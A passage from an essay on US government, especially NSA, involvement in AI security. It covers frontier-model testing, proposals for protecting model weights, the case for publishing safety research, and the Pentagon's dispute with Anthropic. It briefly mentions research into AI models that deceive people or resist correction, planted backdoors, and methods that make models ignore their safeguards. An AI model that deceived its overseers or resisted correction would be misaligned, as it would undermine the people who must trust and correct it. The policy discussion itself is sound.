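| Security standards | A way into every product that follows the standard, in any country | Yes, if outsiders can reproduce or test every choice | Dual_EC_DRBG |
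| Installed equipment | Lasting access to whatever passes through it | Hardly, if the design is secret | Clipper and Crypto AG |
| Control of publication | Time to exploit a weakness before anyone fixes it | No | IBM's silence about differential cryptanalysis |

Warnings and advice are the easiest to accept, because the company decides what to do with them. Equipment needs the most caution. A sealed government device on the company's network could keep every foreign spy away from the model weights and still copy users' conversations.

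The NSA's role in model testing begins before the company agrees to anything. Under the White House's June 2026 order, the agency's director uses the classified hacking tests to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Their developers can then choose to give the government up to 30 days of early access.

According to Breaking Defense's *Trump executive order on AI gives central role to NSA* (2026), the government doesn't have to tell developers how their models did on its test. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a think tank, objected that a company can't see or contest the test. "You can decline the program," he wrote. "You can't decline the label." The label doesn't block a release, since the order creates no compulsory licence (House Republican Policy Committee summary, 2026), but a company that disputes it has no results to cite.

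### What security specialists propose

Nevo and colleagues' report is the usual starting point for work on protecting model weights. It identifies 38 ways to attack them, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, a security company whose chief executive co-wrote the report. The report also defines five security levels, from Level 1, which stops amateurs, to Level 5, which might stop a top-priority operation by the most capable governments. The later *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) starts to turn Level 5 into detailed requirements.

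Sella Nevo, the report's lead author, argues in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that companies won't achieve this alone, because they suffer only part of the harm from a break-in. If a foreign government plants a backdoor to use in a future war, for example, it doesn't reduce the company's profits in peacetime. A company that spends heavily on security also risks falling behind competitors that don't. He therefore wants the government to develop the necessary tools now, even if companies don't use all of them until models become more dangerous.

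Under his plan, the NSA and CISA would develop methods for auditing AI companies' code, including the outside software they depend on, and share them with the companies. Every three months, the NSA, Cyber Command and the CIA would attack important AI systems using zero-days, physical break-ins, deception and the login details of a simulated rogue employee. Intelligence agencies would send companies regular threat reports, and the government would speed up clearances for key staff.

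The code audits would be relatively easy to trust, because companies could run the tools themselves. The attacks with zero-days would be more awkward for the NSA. Nevo wants companies to fix critical weaknesses quickly, but if the flaw is in a popular operating system, only its maker can fix it for good. The agency would then have to reveal a flaw it may be using against foreign targets, or leave it open at the company it was supposed to be helping. Nevo doesn't explain how the government should choose. The NSA could use only flaws the government has already decided to disclose, though this would make the exercise less realistic.

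Nevo also proposes highly secure data centres that the government would own and run in partnership with companies, as it does with its national laboratories. He expects them to cost tens of billions of dollars and suggests starting with small prototypes. Such a centre could be the best available protection against foreign spies. It would also put the weights and perhaps users' data on government property, where a company might struggle to keep an independent record of what officials do. Nevo's list of attack routes includes "intentional backdoors in algorithms, protocols, or products", so a company should inspect government equipment as carefully as anyone else's.

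Mitch and colleagues write that companies might refuse to let a government red team in because they fear for their trade secrets and customers' privacy, or worry that the testers will disrupt their work or find weaknesses that bring more government scrutiny. The researchers suggest agreeing on the limits of each test beforehand and starting with a "purple team", in which the attackers work openly with the company's defenders. A surprise attack better tests whether the defenders would notice a real one, but an open exercise lets them watch what the government's staff do, which is valuable to a company that doesn't fully trust those staff.

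There are practical obstacles too. Government red teams were already short of staff, and those at CISA lost people in 2025. Mitch and colleagues also expect voluntary cooperation to bring only limited improvements, because each company would choose which measures to adopt. They think compulsory standards would protect model weights best but cost the industry most.

They recommend that NIST take the lead on the standards themselves, with public drafts and comments from industry and academics. Many measures that AI companies need, such as limits on how fast data can leave a system, still have no detailed standard. NIST's process is slow for a fast-moving field, but it lets outsiders challenge an unexplained choice before anyone builds it into equipment.

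### Safety researchers need to publish

Some researchers study whether AI models might deceive people, resist correction or help with dangerous attacks. They too want companies to guard the weights, since a thief can remove a model's safeguards. But their work does little good unless others can read it, because other developers need to know which methods work and independent researchers need enough detail to find mistakes.

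Government testers have access that outsiders don't. In May 2026, NIST (2026) announced new agreements between companies and CAISI. Developers often give CAISI versions of their models with some or all safeguards removed, and experts from across the government can take part in the tests. The agreements also allow testing on classified systems. This access probably makes the tests better at finding dangerous abilities, but it may also put some of the best evidence where most safety researchers can't see it.

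Officials may also be restricting unclassified findings. In a June letter, Senator Budd's office (2026) asked two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its test results for frontier models. The letter doesn't confirm those reports. VandeHei could find no clear reason for the secrecy around the models that the administration has rejected or pulled back. Some safety researchers may be glad that officials held back a dangerous model, but unless officials publish the evidence, other developers can't learn to avoid the same danger, and outsiders can't tell whether safety was the real reason.

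The secrecy around differential cryptanalysis is a useful precedent, because designers elsewhere made mistakes that knowing the method would have revealed. If the government classified a new way to make models ignore their safeguards, developers who didn't know about it could likewise keep releasing models vulnerable to it.

Researchers have good reasons to keep some results private. For example, a complete account of how testers got a model to plan a cyberattack would also help attackers. But researchers can often leave out the instructions and still report what the model did, how often, and how they measured it.

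The rules for protecting weights shouldn't affect publication much, because they mainly control who can copy a set of files. Know-how is harder to protect because, according to RAND's follow-up report on the techniques behind AI progress, it is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's expertise. Keeping it secret would mean restricting what researchers say to one another. This would directly affect safety researchers, who often need to discuss exactly how a company trained a model.

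A researcher's legal position depends partly on who pays for the work. President Obama's 2009 Executive Order 13526 lets officials classify information only if the government owns it, controls it or had someone produce it. An independent university team's work is therefore fairly safe from classification, but work done with government money or on classified systems may not be. Leonard Adleman turned down NSA funding in 1980 for this reason. Clearances would also exclude many foreign researchers. Mitch and colleagues suggest lighter background checks that could include them, but the government would need new legal powers to run these checks.

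A company and a safety researcher may therefore respond differently to the same offer. The company may accept secrecy in return for a warning about spies. The researcher has more to lose from secrecy and should find out before starting work who can block publication and on what grounds.

### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A company's freedom to refuse the NSA also depends on the Department of Defense, which includes the agency. The department began using Anthropic's Claude models in military operations in 2024, according to the court order in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). Anthropic then refused to remove restrictions on lethal autonomous warfare and on surveillance of American citizens.

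The department could have stopped buying from Anthropic, but instead it turned to a rarely used law on supply-chain security, as the *Yale Journal on Regulation*'s blog Notice & Comment explains. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), on 27 February and 3 March 2026 President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered all federal agencies to stop using its products permanently, and banned defence contractors from doing any business with it, even on work unrelated to the military. Taken literally, the ban could have cut Anthropic off from much of its computing power, because the company rents data centres from Amazon and Google, which are also defence contractors.

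In court, the government's lawyers described a narrower restriction than the original announcement had. They said contractors could keep using Claude for work outside the department and, in some circumstances, even to write software for military systems, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*. But a contractor that had read only the announcement would have had good reason to avoid Anthropic altogether.

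The courts have disagreed about the case. DiMolfetta reports that a federal judge in California temporarily blocked parts of the government's action, and the court later called the government's record "slim" in an order. On 25 September, a federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* that balancing the risks of new technology was Hegseth's responsibility (Krumins and Ligon, 2026).

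The department was reasonably worried that if soldiers rely on a model, its maker might change it or refuse a use at a critical moment. That is a good reason to choose another supplier for military work, but a much weaker reason to stop contractors from using Claude in their other business.

The court's reasoning could also expose other AI companies to the same designation if they lost the department's trust. At the hearing, two of the three judges suggested that the unpredictability of AI and the government's lack of trust in Anthropic were reason enough for the designation, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Judge Neomi Rao called the technology "a fundamental black box", a description that would fit any leading model. *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026), from the technology trade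 group CCIA, criticises the ruling for widening the definition of a supply-chain risk and leaving contractors uncertain.

On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that companies now risk punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree. The case was still open in November.

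There is no public evidence that the NSA asked for the designation. DiMolfetta reports that the agency obtained exceptions that let it keep using Anthropic's models. It was experimenting with the company's most advanced technology while its parent department treated the company as a security risk. This isn't necessarily inconsistent, because a controlled experiment is less risky than depending on a model in combat. But it shows that the NSA can keep benefiting from a company's work while the department punishes that company.

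An AI company that wants to refuse an NSA request now has to consider how the department might respond. The industry has some influence too. In May 2026 Trump declined to sign an earlier version of the testing order, which asked for 90 days of early access instead of 30, because he didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. But the cut to 30 days helped every developer, and a company that refuses an NSA request may have to do so alone.
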